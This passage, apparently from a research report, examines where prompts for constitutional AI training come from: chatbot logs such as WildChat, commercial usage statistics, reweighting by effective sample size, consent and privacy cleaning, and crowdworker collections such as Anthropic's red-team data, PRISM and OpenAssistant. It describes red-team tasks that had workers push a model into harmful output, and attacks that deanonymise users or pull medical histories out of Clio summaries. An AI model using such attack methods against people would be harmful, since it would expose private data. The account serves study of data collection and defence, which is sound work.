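Copilot is also an imperfect basis for comparison. In the first ten days of the study period, 62 percent of its tasks were simple factual lookups and 5 percent were attempts to reach a website, as when someone types "facebook". Part of the contrast with WildChat therefore comes from the search engine rather than the people using it. Identifying WildChat users by IP address also makes one heavy user whose address keeps changing look like several light users. That could hide differences between light and heavy users within WildChat, but it doesn't affect the overall difference between the two services.

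### Who uses commercial assistants

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, conducted the largest study of ChatGPT use. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, they classified 1.58 million messages from May 2024 to July 2025, all from logged-in adults on consumer plans. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of usage. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. In WildChat, help with writing alone made up 62 percent of English conversations.

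ChatGPT's user base changed as it grew. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked for a task to be done, and 11 percent expressed something without asking for either. Quartz reports that technical help, which includes programming, data analysis and calculations, fell from 12 percent to about 5 percent in a year, and that users under 26 made up 46 percent of the data.

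OpenAI's 2026 updates show the same broadening. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up more than half of active users, and that relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users under 35 still sent the most messages, but that older users are catching up. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

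OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal accounts and excludes the coding tool Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses. The age figures cover only users who reported their age.

Claude's conversations have a different mix. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai in February. Personal use had risen from 35 to 42 percent in three months, partly because more casual users had signed up. Personal use was 44 percent among the newest users, compared with 38 percent among people who had joined a year earlier. The requests most typical of newcomers included haikus, sports scores and food for a party, while long-standing users asked more about AI research and managing code.

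The June edition, also from Anthropic (2026), includes a survey of about 9,700 people, linked to their usage. Roughly 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment. Drivers, food workers and builders were underrepresented. The survey left out infrequent users, so it probably describes committed users better than casual ones.

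In the same report, personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, when people brought more medical questions and requests for emotional support. A developer who samples only weekdays would therefore collect fewer of the prompts needed to train a model on a principle about caring for users.

Broad categories can also hide local concerns. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category, for example, can cover both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. When they grouped each country's conversations by similarity, without fixed categories, they found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, health and wellness in India and Brazil, and self-reflection in Brazil.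 Conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves grew to roughly a fifth or more of the total in every country.

The donors aren't representative of their countries, since all of them did paid online tasks, two thirds were men, and half of those in Pakistan were 24 or younger. Still, their conversations show what a log could contain if it included users from these countries. None of the countries is among the nine that Zhao and colleagues list for WildChat.

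### Counting people and counting conversations

The donated histories also show how much a few people can dominate a log. The average donor had 162 conversations, but the median was 60, so the less active half of donors supplied at most 19 percent of all the conversations. The least active quarter had no more than 15 each, or at most 2.3 percent of the total. A developer who draws conversations at random would get very few from that quarter.

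In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied over 500,000 English conversations from WildChat. They found that more than a third involved generating fiction, and that heavy users dominated the fiction. One person revised the same time-travel story about a news editor in more than 30 conversations. Those conversations might add 30 prompts to a training set, but they reflect one person's interests and raise nearly the same questions each time.

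A developer can give each person equal weight by drawing one conversation per person, or by dividing each conversation's weight by that person's number of conversations. The first method would reduce the donated histories to 1,252 prompts. A cap of ten conversations per person would keep more of the data while limiting the influence of the heaviest users.

All of these methods require knowing which conversations belong to the same person. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that looked like shared networks, WildChat-4.8M had 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million addresses. This is about 1.4 conversations per address, compared with about five in the first release. The number of addresses jumped at the same time as the templated traffic, so allowing one vote per address would probably give many votes to software.

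### Reweighting a log

If a log contains too many prompts from one group, a developer can weight each prompt by its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the log. Suppose heavy users sent 90 percent of a company's 10,000 prompts, and the company wants heavy and light users to count equally.

| Group | Prompts | Share of log | Target share | Weight per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
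| Heavy users | 9,000 | 90% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 |
| Light users | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

Each group now has a total weight of 5,000, but the weighted set tells the company less than 10,000 prompts drawn evenly from the two groups would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

**effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)**

The weights sum to 10,000. Their squares sum to 9,000 × 0.309 + 1,000 × 25, or about 27,778, so the effective size is 100,000,000 / 27,778 = 3,600. An average over the weighted set, such as the share of prompts that raise a principle, is about as precise as one from 3,600 prompts drawn in the right proportions. Weighting is still better than discarding 8,000 of the heavy users' prompts, which would leave 2,000.

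In training, a weight of 5 means using the prompt five times as often or counting its comparisons five times as much. If one in 500 prompts from light users raises a certain principle, the log contains two such prompts. Weighting gives them the influence of ten, but they still cover only two situations. The repetition still has some value, because the model can write new answers each time and the software can draw a different principle.

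The effective size falls quickly as a group becomes rarer. If light users had sent only 100 of the 10,000 prompts, each would need a weight of 50, and the effective size would fall to 396. If they had sent none, the formula would divide by zero. Weighting can only make existing prompts count for more, so it can't recover the concerns of people who have no access to the assistant, avoid it, or are too young to use it.

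Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who appear in the log resemble those who don't. A retired builder who finds a chatbot on Hugging Face is probably not typical of retired builders. Giving his prompts a weight of 50 would make the log look balanced by age but give one unusual person a lot of influence.

Even a group's typical users may ask about only part of what concerns them. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) surveyed Italian users and found that those aged 65 or over used generative AI tools for a median of three kinds of activity, compared with six among those aged 18 to 54. People with relevant training also reported more varied use. The older users' narrower range may therefore partly reflect what they have learned to do with the tools, and giving their conversations extra weight would only repeat those few uses.

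### Matching users or matching the public

A developer might reply that a training set should match the requests the assistant will receive rather than represent the general population. This is a reasonable default. A model that handles common requests badly fails most of its users, and a set matched to the population would use comparisons on requests the assistant rarely gets. The developer would also have to guess what people who don't use the assistant would ask. For a principle about clear writing, which applies to nearly every prompt, the assistant's own traffic is probably the best source.

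The public logs do poorly even by this standard, because anonymous visitors to a developers' website in 2023 don't represent ChatGPT's users in 2026 well. Over half of those users mainly use a language other than English. The aim of matching deployment is a reason to use a company's own recent traffic, which most outside researchers can't get.

The users of a model and their purposes also keep changing. The personal share of Claude use rose by seven percentage points in three months, and the Copilot study attributed changes in traffic to new users with different habits. A prompt set matched to last year's users would be out of date for new users, from whom the developer has the fewest prompts.

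The assistant's behaviour affects which users stay and therefore whose conversations the logs hold. Anthropic notes that its comparison of new and long-standing users doesn't include people who signed up and then left. If a chatbot keeps giving dense answers to people who need plain language, some of them will stop using it, and their requests will be missing from the next log. A developer who matches the mix of training prompts to that log will have even fewer prompts for correcting the problem.

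The eviction notice is a harder case because matching the census wouldn't solve it either. Training on a principle about fairness to third parties requires prompts like the landlord's request, which already come up in deployment. Tenants would ask other questions, such as how to respond to a notice. The developer has to ask whom each principle protects and whether those people would write the prompts or only be discussed in them.

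Choosing training prompts to match deployment is hardest to defend when the public wrote the principles. The contributors to the 2023 public constitution roughly represented American adults. If Claude's traffic resembles Anthropic's survey, in which three in ten users had computing or mathematical jobs, training on that traffic would apply the public's principles mostly to requests from a much narrower group.

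## Clearing logs for training: consent and privacy

The conversations most useful for training on a constitution are often the ones that reveal the most about people. Suppose a user writes that her father, a Jehovah's Witness, is refusing a blood transfusion, and that her brother Daniel wants the hospital to overrule him. A good answer has to weigh the father's autonomy and faith against the family's fear of losing him. But the message also discloses the father's religion and illness, and the brother's name. A strict privacy filter would delete it and keep less useful messages, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet.

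Researchers have measured parts of this loss. *FactBench* removed 30.9 percent of prompts, across all subjects, because they contained anonymised text. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested whether cleaning WildChat changes its mix of conversation types, but a type can keep its share while losing its most personal cases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits the filters that developers apply to pretraining text. Its annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences as practical information and 54 as political viewpoints, and one worried about losing health information for people with a particular condition. None of these studies counts the questions about values that a privacy filter removes from a log.

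In the earlier example, about 420 of 182,831 WildChat first messages contained a value tension. Suppose a filter removes 30.9 percent of all messages but 70 percent (an invented rate) of those with a value tension, because people who describe a dilemma usually mention another person. If the developer refills the set from the same filtered log, it will contain about 180 such prompts, and the principle that needs them will get about one useful comparison instead of three.

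Filtering can also remove the prompts that privacy principles apply to. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, one principle used to train Claude is to choose the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy". If no prompt contains anything private, two responses can hardly differ in how well they respect privacy. Invented names and details would work as well as real ones for applying this principle.

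### What users agreed to

Users of the WildChat chatbots had to accept two consent screens before they could type. The first allowed Zhao and colleagues to use the data for research, service improvement and product development, to share or publish it, and to keep it as long as necessary. On the second, users confirmed that their data "may be published or shared". This consent is unusually explicit, but users had to give it to get free access to GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues question how many of them read the agreement or understood its implications.

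LMSYS-Chat-1M relies on a single step. Visitors accepted the website's terms of use, which Zheng and colleagues treat as consent to release the conversations.

Another public collection, *ShareChat*, has no consent step for research. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered its 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Claude and three other assistants had made public. They argue that this method avoids the risk that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. But someone who shares a link to show a friend a recipe hasn't agreed to research or training. People probably also share few conversations about guilt or illness this way.

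Commercial assistants handle consent to training through account settings. ChatGPT's setting, like Claude's, allows training on conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026.

| Source | How people agree | What they agree to | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Consent screen and second confirmation | Research, product development, publication | Personal details that the software found |
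| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Terms of use | Release of conversations | Conversations in which the team found personal details |
| ShareChat | No research consent; users published a link | Public access to the link | Personal details that the software found |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Training unless the user opts out | Training and improving models | Temporary chats |
| Claude, personal accounts | A setting that starts switched on | Improving Claude | Incognito chats |

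Business accounts come under separate rules, and OpenAI does not train on their data by default.

Even when a user turns off Anthropic's model improvement setting, Anthropic may train on chats the user sends as feedback, and may train internal safety models on conversations that its safety classifiers flag. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the setting off keeps new and stored conversations out of future training runs, but doesn't remove them from runs that have already begun or models that already exist. OpenAI says only that it won't train on new conversations after a user opts out.

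None of these arrangements involves getting consent from the people a user writes about. Daniel and his father have not accepted any terms and may not know that the conversation exists. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use the entire conversation, including material the user copied in from another service. If the daughter pastes in an email from her brother, whether his words can be used for training depends on her setting.

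The agreements also contain little about values. A person who agrees to let her conversations be used for product development or to improve a model might expect the model to make fewer coding mistakes. Constitutional training instead uses her question to teach the model which answers to prefer on faith or family. She has no say in the principle behind those preferences, and the model may learn to give an answer she would reject. A developer could reply that a better answer to her question is an improvement she agreed to. That argument is reasonable for a principle about clarity but less convincing for a contested one about medical autonomy.

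Consent also affects which questions remain in the training data. People can ask their most sensitive questions in a temporary or incognito chat, or opt out of training altogether. Developers should respect those choices, but, like privacy filters, the choices probably remove more conversations about illness than about code.

### How WildChat removed personal details

Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web links in at least ten languages. They used Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal details, along with software that recognises names in text and rules of their own. They looked up the country and state for each IP address, then replaced the address with a hash, a code computed from the address that is the same every time. They published the hashes along with each user's approximate location, browser details and language settings.

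In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector over 5,000 English conversations, one per IP address, to check what personal information remained. The detector flagged some in more than 70 percent of them, mostly the names of people and organisations. This figure overstates the harm, since many of the names may belong to fictional characters, but the researchers also found real people's contact details and one real passport number. Personal information also appeared in unexpected places, including 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of requests to edit code.

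The researchers also had GPT-4 label sensitive topics. Almost 15 percent of the conversations mentioned a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that the usual categories of personal information don't cover. Healthcare came up in 4.1 percent, and politics or religion in 0.7 percent. One user's message about feeling lonely during their parents' divorce contained no name or number for a detector to find.

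Gupta and colleagues report that Mireshghallah and colleagues alerted WildChat's creators, who then removed more of the sensitive material. Anyone who downloaded the earlier version may still have it.

Long conversations are harder to clean than short ones. As *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) explains, if a document names someone four times and the software masks three of them, the person is still just as identifiable. Suppose a tool catches 95 percent of mentions and its misses are independent. It has a 95 percent chance of fully removing a name that appears once, but only a 36 percent chance if the name appears 20 times. Conversations in which someone comes to depend on a chatbot over 80 exchanges are therefore among the riskiest to use.

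Newer tools, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, take more account of context. Privacy Filter is a small model that masks personal details and can run on a developer's own computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the model covers eight kinds of data, struggles with text in languages other than English and doesn't guarantee anonymisation that satisfies the law. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses, which means another person reads the conversation.

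The hashes create a different risk. They hide the address but still show which conversations came from it, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could combine them with the browser details to link one user's conversations. Gupta and colleagues linked conversations even across addresses, grouping 12,947 hashed addresses into an estimated 10,082 users to avoid counting anyone twice. Linked conversations may identify someone even when no single one would, for example if one mentions an employer, another a rare illness and a third a small town.

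A developer needs some of the logged hashes and browser details to limit how much one heavy user contributes to the prompt set. It is probably safest to apply that limit first and then delete both before anyone else handles the prompts.

### Identifying people from what they write

Xin and colleagues tested how much a cleaned dataset still reveals to someone who knows a little about a person in it. They took patient profiles from medical exam questions and removed the personal details with a commercial tool. They picked three facts about each patient, reworded them, and used them to search for the matching record. An attacker could infer 74 percent of the original information. The patients weren't real, but someone who knows a chatbot user could have the same kind of partial knowledge.

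Xin and colleagues also trained a model on the private records and had it write new ones, but 48 percent of the information was still recoverable from the synthetic text. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to training to limit any single record's influence, gave the strongest protection. But the resulting medical notes were less useful for answering the exam questions than no notes at all, and writing quality fell by 36 percent.

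In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model internet access and had it identify people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. It identified, with high precision, users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project that interviewed people about AI. They report that the model matched what would take a dedicated human investigator hours. Many people were once safe because nobody would spend that long identifying them, and they conclude that this protection no longer holds.

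### How a prompt can resurface

A model trained on a log may reveal some of its contents even if nobody publishes the log. This can happen through memorisation, in which a model learns a stretch of its training text closely enough to reproduce it. Training a model to predict text raises the probability of each word given the words before it, so the model may learn an unusual sequence, such as a full name followed by a diagnosis, even if it occurs in only one conversation. A later user who types a similar beginning could then receive the rest.

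Mireshghallah and colleagues, citing Nasr and colleagues (2023), warn that language models tend to memorise large amounts of data and can leak it. Anthropic says its models don't store text like a database, and that it trains Claude not to repeat personal data. Both statements can be true, since a model can learn general patterns from most of its data and still reproduce a few passages.

The risk probably differs between the stages of constitutional training. Training on revised answers could teach the model to repeat Daniel's name and his father's illness, if an answer to the daughter mentions them. Reinforcement learning works from scores, so it doesn't directly push the model's answers towards the user's words. But the answers can still repeat private details, and training may reinforce those answers if they score well.

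Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, which puts privacy in conflict with reweighting. If a developer gives a small group's prompts a weight of 50, the model may train on the same personal message 50 times. Using 50 versions with different names and circumstances instead would lower this risk.

### Legal limits

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or its own legitimate interests. Silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so a company that trains on chats unless users object generally needs another basis. It generally also needs one to use data about people who were never asked. The law sets stricter conditions for data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, which many questions about values involve.

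These rules don't apply to anonymous data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives three criteria for anonymity, taken from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. The data must contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person. Nobody should be able to match it to information about the same person elsewhere, or draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual from it. The appendix also uses a test from Britain's privacy regulator, which is whether a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public source, could identify someone from the data.

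Removing Daniel's name might not meet these criteria. A neighbour who knows that a local Jehovah's Witness with a son and a daughter is in hospital could recognise the family and learn that they disagree about his treatment.

The law also gives people rights over data that a company already holds. Anthropic says users can ask for a copy of their data, object to its use or request its deletion. It adds that these rights have limits and are complex to apply to training data. For business products, the customer decides how to handle the data and Anthropic processes it on the customer's behalf. A hospital that uses Claude therefore has its own responsibilities for what its staff type about patients.

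### Using summaries instead of conversations

A developer can learn what a log contains without anyone reading it. Anthropic does this with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. A model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. *Values in the Wild* also relied on aggregate results.

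*Clio* reports that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no group that contained private data. In another test, the tool recovered the categories of 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

A developer who works only from summaries doesn't have the prompts themselves. A summary such as "users ask whether to override a relative's medical wishes" shows that the subject comes up and how often, but it isn't a message that a model can be trained to answer. The developer can use such summaries to guide how new prompts are generated. The minimum group size also removes rare concerns, which may include those of small religious communities or people with uncommon disabilities.

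Mistakes are also harder to find when researchers can't read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside institutions each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only grouped results. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also warns that if a question assumes every conversation has some feature, the model will report that feature even where it is absent. If the model were asked which values conflict in a request to sort a list, it would probably name a conflict unless "none" were an option.

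Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio running on WildChat conversations mixed with synthetic medical chats. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65 percent of the target chats. When the attack returned a disease, it was nearly always the correct one. The attack succeeded less often on larger datasets.

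Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack on its real system impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the pilot and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design, and that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. The results are compatible, because the London team examined finished summaries while the attack required tampering with the data beforehand. An attacker also has to see the summaries, so the risk is lower for a developer who uses them only internally.

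### Rewriting the person out of the prompt

A developer who needs actual prompts can keep the dilemma in each one and change the details that identify the person. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) found that replacing details with truthful generalisations, such as "a northern town" for a town's name, kept a text much more useful than deleting them, with little loss of privacy. The study did not test chat logs.

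Unlike the records a medical researcher needs, a training prompt doesn't have to be accurate. A developer can move the family to another country, give the father a different illness and turn the brother into an aunt. This is safer than rewording the message, because the experiment by Xin and colleagues showed that newly written text can still carry the original facts.

Changing some details also changes the question. If the rewritten prompt made the father a Catholic, his religion would no longer forbid the transfusion. Mentioning only his "personal beliefs" would protect his privacy better, but the model would no longer have to deal with a specific doctrine, so the prompt would be a weaker test of a principle about respecting faith.

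Rewriting also tends to remove the user's spelling, hesitations and one-sided account of events, which are among the reasons for using real conversations. Someone has to check that the rewrite keeps the dilemma, and a human checker would need to see the original. A model could check instead, but it might miss the same details that the rewriting model missed.

### Keeping logs inside the company

A company can use logged conversations internally without releasing them. Anthropic says it separates chats from user IDs before using them and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. Removing the ID doesn't change what the user wrote, so any name the user typed would remain unless the filter caught it. But the company can limit who has access, delete a conversation before the next training run, and keep long exchanges that would be too risky to publish.

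Keeping logs internal doesn't prevent a released model from reproducing something it memorised, and the stored logs could still leak in a security breach. It also prevents outsiders from checking whose dilemmas the developer chose or which ones its privacy filter removed. Anthropic's pilot gave outside researchers some access, but Anthropic found it slow and resource-intensive. The pilot studied how people use Claude, so it did not show which conversations became training prompts.

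## Commissioning prompts from crowdworkers

A developer who can't find enough questions about values in logged conversations, or can't clear them for training, can pay people to write some. Chatbot users choose what to ask, but paid workers have to fit their ideas to a researcher's instructions, which largely determine which values come up.

### Asking for help and asking for harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks that Anthropic gave to workers in the United States. In the first, workers asked a model for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. The second was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". After each message, workers saw two replies and picked the more helpful one in the first task or the more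 harmful one in the second.

Each conversation continued from the reply the crowdworkers had picked, so red-team conversations tended to get worse. Bai, Jones and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour, and say it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A developer who uses the later messages as prompts will get many that follow a harmful reply, and probably few in which the user argues with a refusal.

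The researchers also sent a list of ideas to a group of about 30 regular workers. The ideas included having the model turn an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one, asking whether it had a family, and asking "Why is it important to include machine screws when cooking pasta?" Hardly anyone would ask the pasta question for their own purposes, but it tests whether a model will contradict a false assumption, so a principle about honesty applies to it. Likewise, a principle against pretending to be human applies to the question about a family. Nothing on the list involves a disabled user who needs plainer answers, so a principle about such users would have relevant prompts only if a worker happened to think of them.

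*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the second task more fully. That task also supplied human-written prompts for the first constitutional training. The instructions gave a few example topics and told workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. Workers wrote a short description of their plan before they started. The project collected 38,961 of these attacks.

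Reviewers assigned up to two topics to each of 1,000 randomly sampled attacks. The most common were discrimination, hate speech or offensive language, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. This mix might be expected, since the task asked for obnoxious and offensive output. The models had learned some Python, but the researchers saw no attempts to get malicious code. They say they could have mentioned code in the instructions but kept the task open to encourage creativity.

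Among the common topics, requests involving lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. They are probably more useful for constitutional training, because if a model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses, the feedback model is more likely to get two different answers to compare.

### Who wrote Anthropic's prompts

Published counts of the people who wrote these prompts disagree. Zheng and colleagues list 143 users for Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team data, while Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list 115. Anthropic's demographic surveys had 115 respondents from the general pool and 28 from the regular group, or 143 in total, so both papers probably count survey respondents rather than writers. Ganguli and colleagues report 324 workers for the red-team task alone.

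Of the 143 respondents, 79 percent were white and 66 percent had a college degree, twice the national share. Only two were Hispanic, two were 65 or older, and 131 reported no disability. Different recruitment can change this mix. In *STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming project that was also limited to US residents, 24 percent of participants were Black, compared with 8 percent of Anthropic's respondents, and 13 percent were Hispanic, compared with 1 percent.

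A small number of workers wrote most of the text. About 50 of the 324 red-team workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks, or more than 600 each. The effective-size formula used for weighted logs also works for writers:

**effective writers = 1 / (sum of squared shares) = 1 / (50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073²) ≈ 77**

The collection's authorship is therefore at most as varied as if 77 people had contributed equally. The equivalent number is lower than 77 because output also varied within each of the two groups. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of the helpfulness and red-team data combined.

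Anthropic's pay structure probably added to the repetition. Most workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term that started with a given letter and described a given group. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce dozens of attacks with little thought, and nearly all would involve the same principle.

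### What changes when the instruction changes

The best evidence on the effect of instructions comes from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations from late 2023. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the research platform Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models, two under each of three instructions.

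The unguided instruction let participants talk about anything. The values instruction asked for something "important to you or that represents your values", and suggested work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture. The controversy instruction asked for a topic that people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree about.

The researchers grouped opening messages by similarity, which sorted 70 percent of them into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. The values instruction produced more conversations about relationships, job searches and religion, and the controversy instruction produced more about abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the instruction.

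The same people wrote under all three instructions, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain these shifts. However, the study was not a randomised experiment, because participants chose the order themselves.

Relationships, work and religion are also among the examples in the values instruction, so participants may have been following the examples as much as expressing their own priorities. The instruction gave no such example to people who care most about animals or craftsmanship. The date probably affected the prompts too, since collection began less than two months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A developer who repeated the controversy instruction today would probably get different controversies.

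Kirk and colleagues also estimated how well a person's identity predicted the topic after accounting for the instruction. Eleven percent of their estimates were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. Identity therefore had some effect, but the instruction was linked to 21 of the 22 topics. This comparison is rough because real differences are harder to detect in small groups.

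Different people also often asked the same question. In 84 percent of the small clusters of similar prompts that the researchers examined, the writers were at least as diverse as a random draw. One cluster, about whether God exists, had seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People who asked the same question still preferred different answers. Constitutional training would use their prompts without their preferences, because AI feedback replaces human ratings. Recruiting in many countries therefore adds less diversity to constitutional training than to a dataset of ratings.

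### Rules that leave a principle without prompts

OpenAssistant, an open project to build a free chatbot, relied on volunteers. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people took part and the data covers 35 languages. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. As a result, 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations consist of a single unanswered prompt. Constitutional training can still use these prompts because it generates its own answers.

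OpenAssistant's guidelines asked volunteers for questions that reflect real needs, including some without a clear answer. They also told volunteers not to write jailbreaks or requests that the assistant could only refuse, the kinds of prompts Anthropic's red-team task was meant to produce. A developer who used only OpenAssistant prompts would have few to which principles about refusing harmful requests apply.

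The guidelines also ruled out typing errors and prompts without a clear request. Yet volunteers who wrote the assistant's replies had instructions to ask for clarification whenever a request was unclear. If everyone followed both rules, unclear requests would be rare, and the public constitution's principle about clarification would apply to few prompts.

The volunteer group was large but not balanced. Of the 270 who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89 percent were male, and the median age was 26. The survey probably reached the most active volunteers, but they matter most here because a few heavy contributors wrote much of the data. Spanish was the second main language because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community had publicised the project.

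### Good prompts with similar answers

Community Alignment, which Meta collected in 2025, reused PRISM's wording about values. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to rate answers to ready-made prompts and then write their own. Two thirds of the resulting comparisons are not in English. The median participant held 26 conversations, and the most active held 249.

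| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | What the instructions asked for | How much each person wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team data | 324 US crowdworkers | Make the model say harmful things | About 50 people wrote about 80% |
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers on Prolific | Two conversations each: unguided, about values, about a controversy | Median of 6 conversations |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers contributed | Real needs; no jailbreaks or requests that force a refusal | A few people wrote a large share |
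| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid people in five countries | Something related to the writer's values, after ready-made prompts | Median of 26 conversations, maximum 249 |

The research behind Community Alignment also shows that, even with a good prompt, the answers people choose between need to reflect different values. If a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, for example, some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. The researchers had 21 models answer 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. When they sampled four answers per prompt in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority. Telling a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

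The researchers then used PRISM's prompts to test how varying the answers affected training. GPT-4o picked the answer that best fitted a given value, and the team trained other models on its choices. This is close to constitutional training, where a model also judges answers by a written standard. With traditional values as the standard, one small model trained on PRISM's original answers beat its untrained version in 56 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change. When trained on the deliberately varied answers, it won 81 percent.

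A developer who pays for prompts about faith may therefore get little training signal from them if the model gives two secular answers to each. In the earlier formula for a principle's training signal, better instructions increase *raise*, the share of prompts that bring up the principle, but not necessarily *differ*, the chance that the two answers treat it differently.

### Consent, quotas and rare questions

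Crowdworkers know that they are writing for researchers, which resolves part of the consent problem. PRISM's participants gave informed consent, and both PRISM and Community Alignment told people not to include details that could identify them. Workers can also invent the people they write about, such as a sick brother in a family dispute, so that no real relative's illness ends up in the training data. Kirk and colleagues warn that some privacy risk remains because the conversations are sensitive.

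Workers can also supply prompts that a privacy filter would remove from a log. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks in which workers tried to extract personal information, such as home addresses, from the model. A principle about respecting privacy applies directly to these attacks. But before publishing the data, Anthropic removed personal details that its own filter matched, so the public version may be less useful for that principle.

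Quotas let a developer decide in advance who will write the prompts. PRISM used samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity, along with 33 smaller studies in other countries. Without the country limits, Europeans and North Americans would have filled most of the places. The dataset still leans towards white, Western and educated people. It also includes only people who speak English and do paid online tasks, so quotas can't make it representative of the world's population.

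The biggest advantage is probably access to rare questions. If 0.23 percent of logged first messages contain a conflict between the user's values, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh found in WildChat, a developer would have to search about 435,000 messages to find 1,000 such conflicts. Crowdworkers can write 1,000 on request. PRISM's participants earned £10.50 each, at £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, for six conversations and a survey. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would cost about £1,750 in wages. Some of the prompts would not fit the request, and fees and staff time would add to the cost. Anthropic's red-team workers cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

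### Short requests and low stakes

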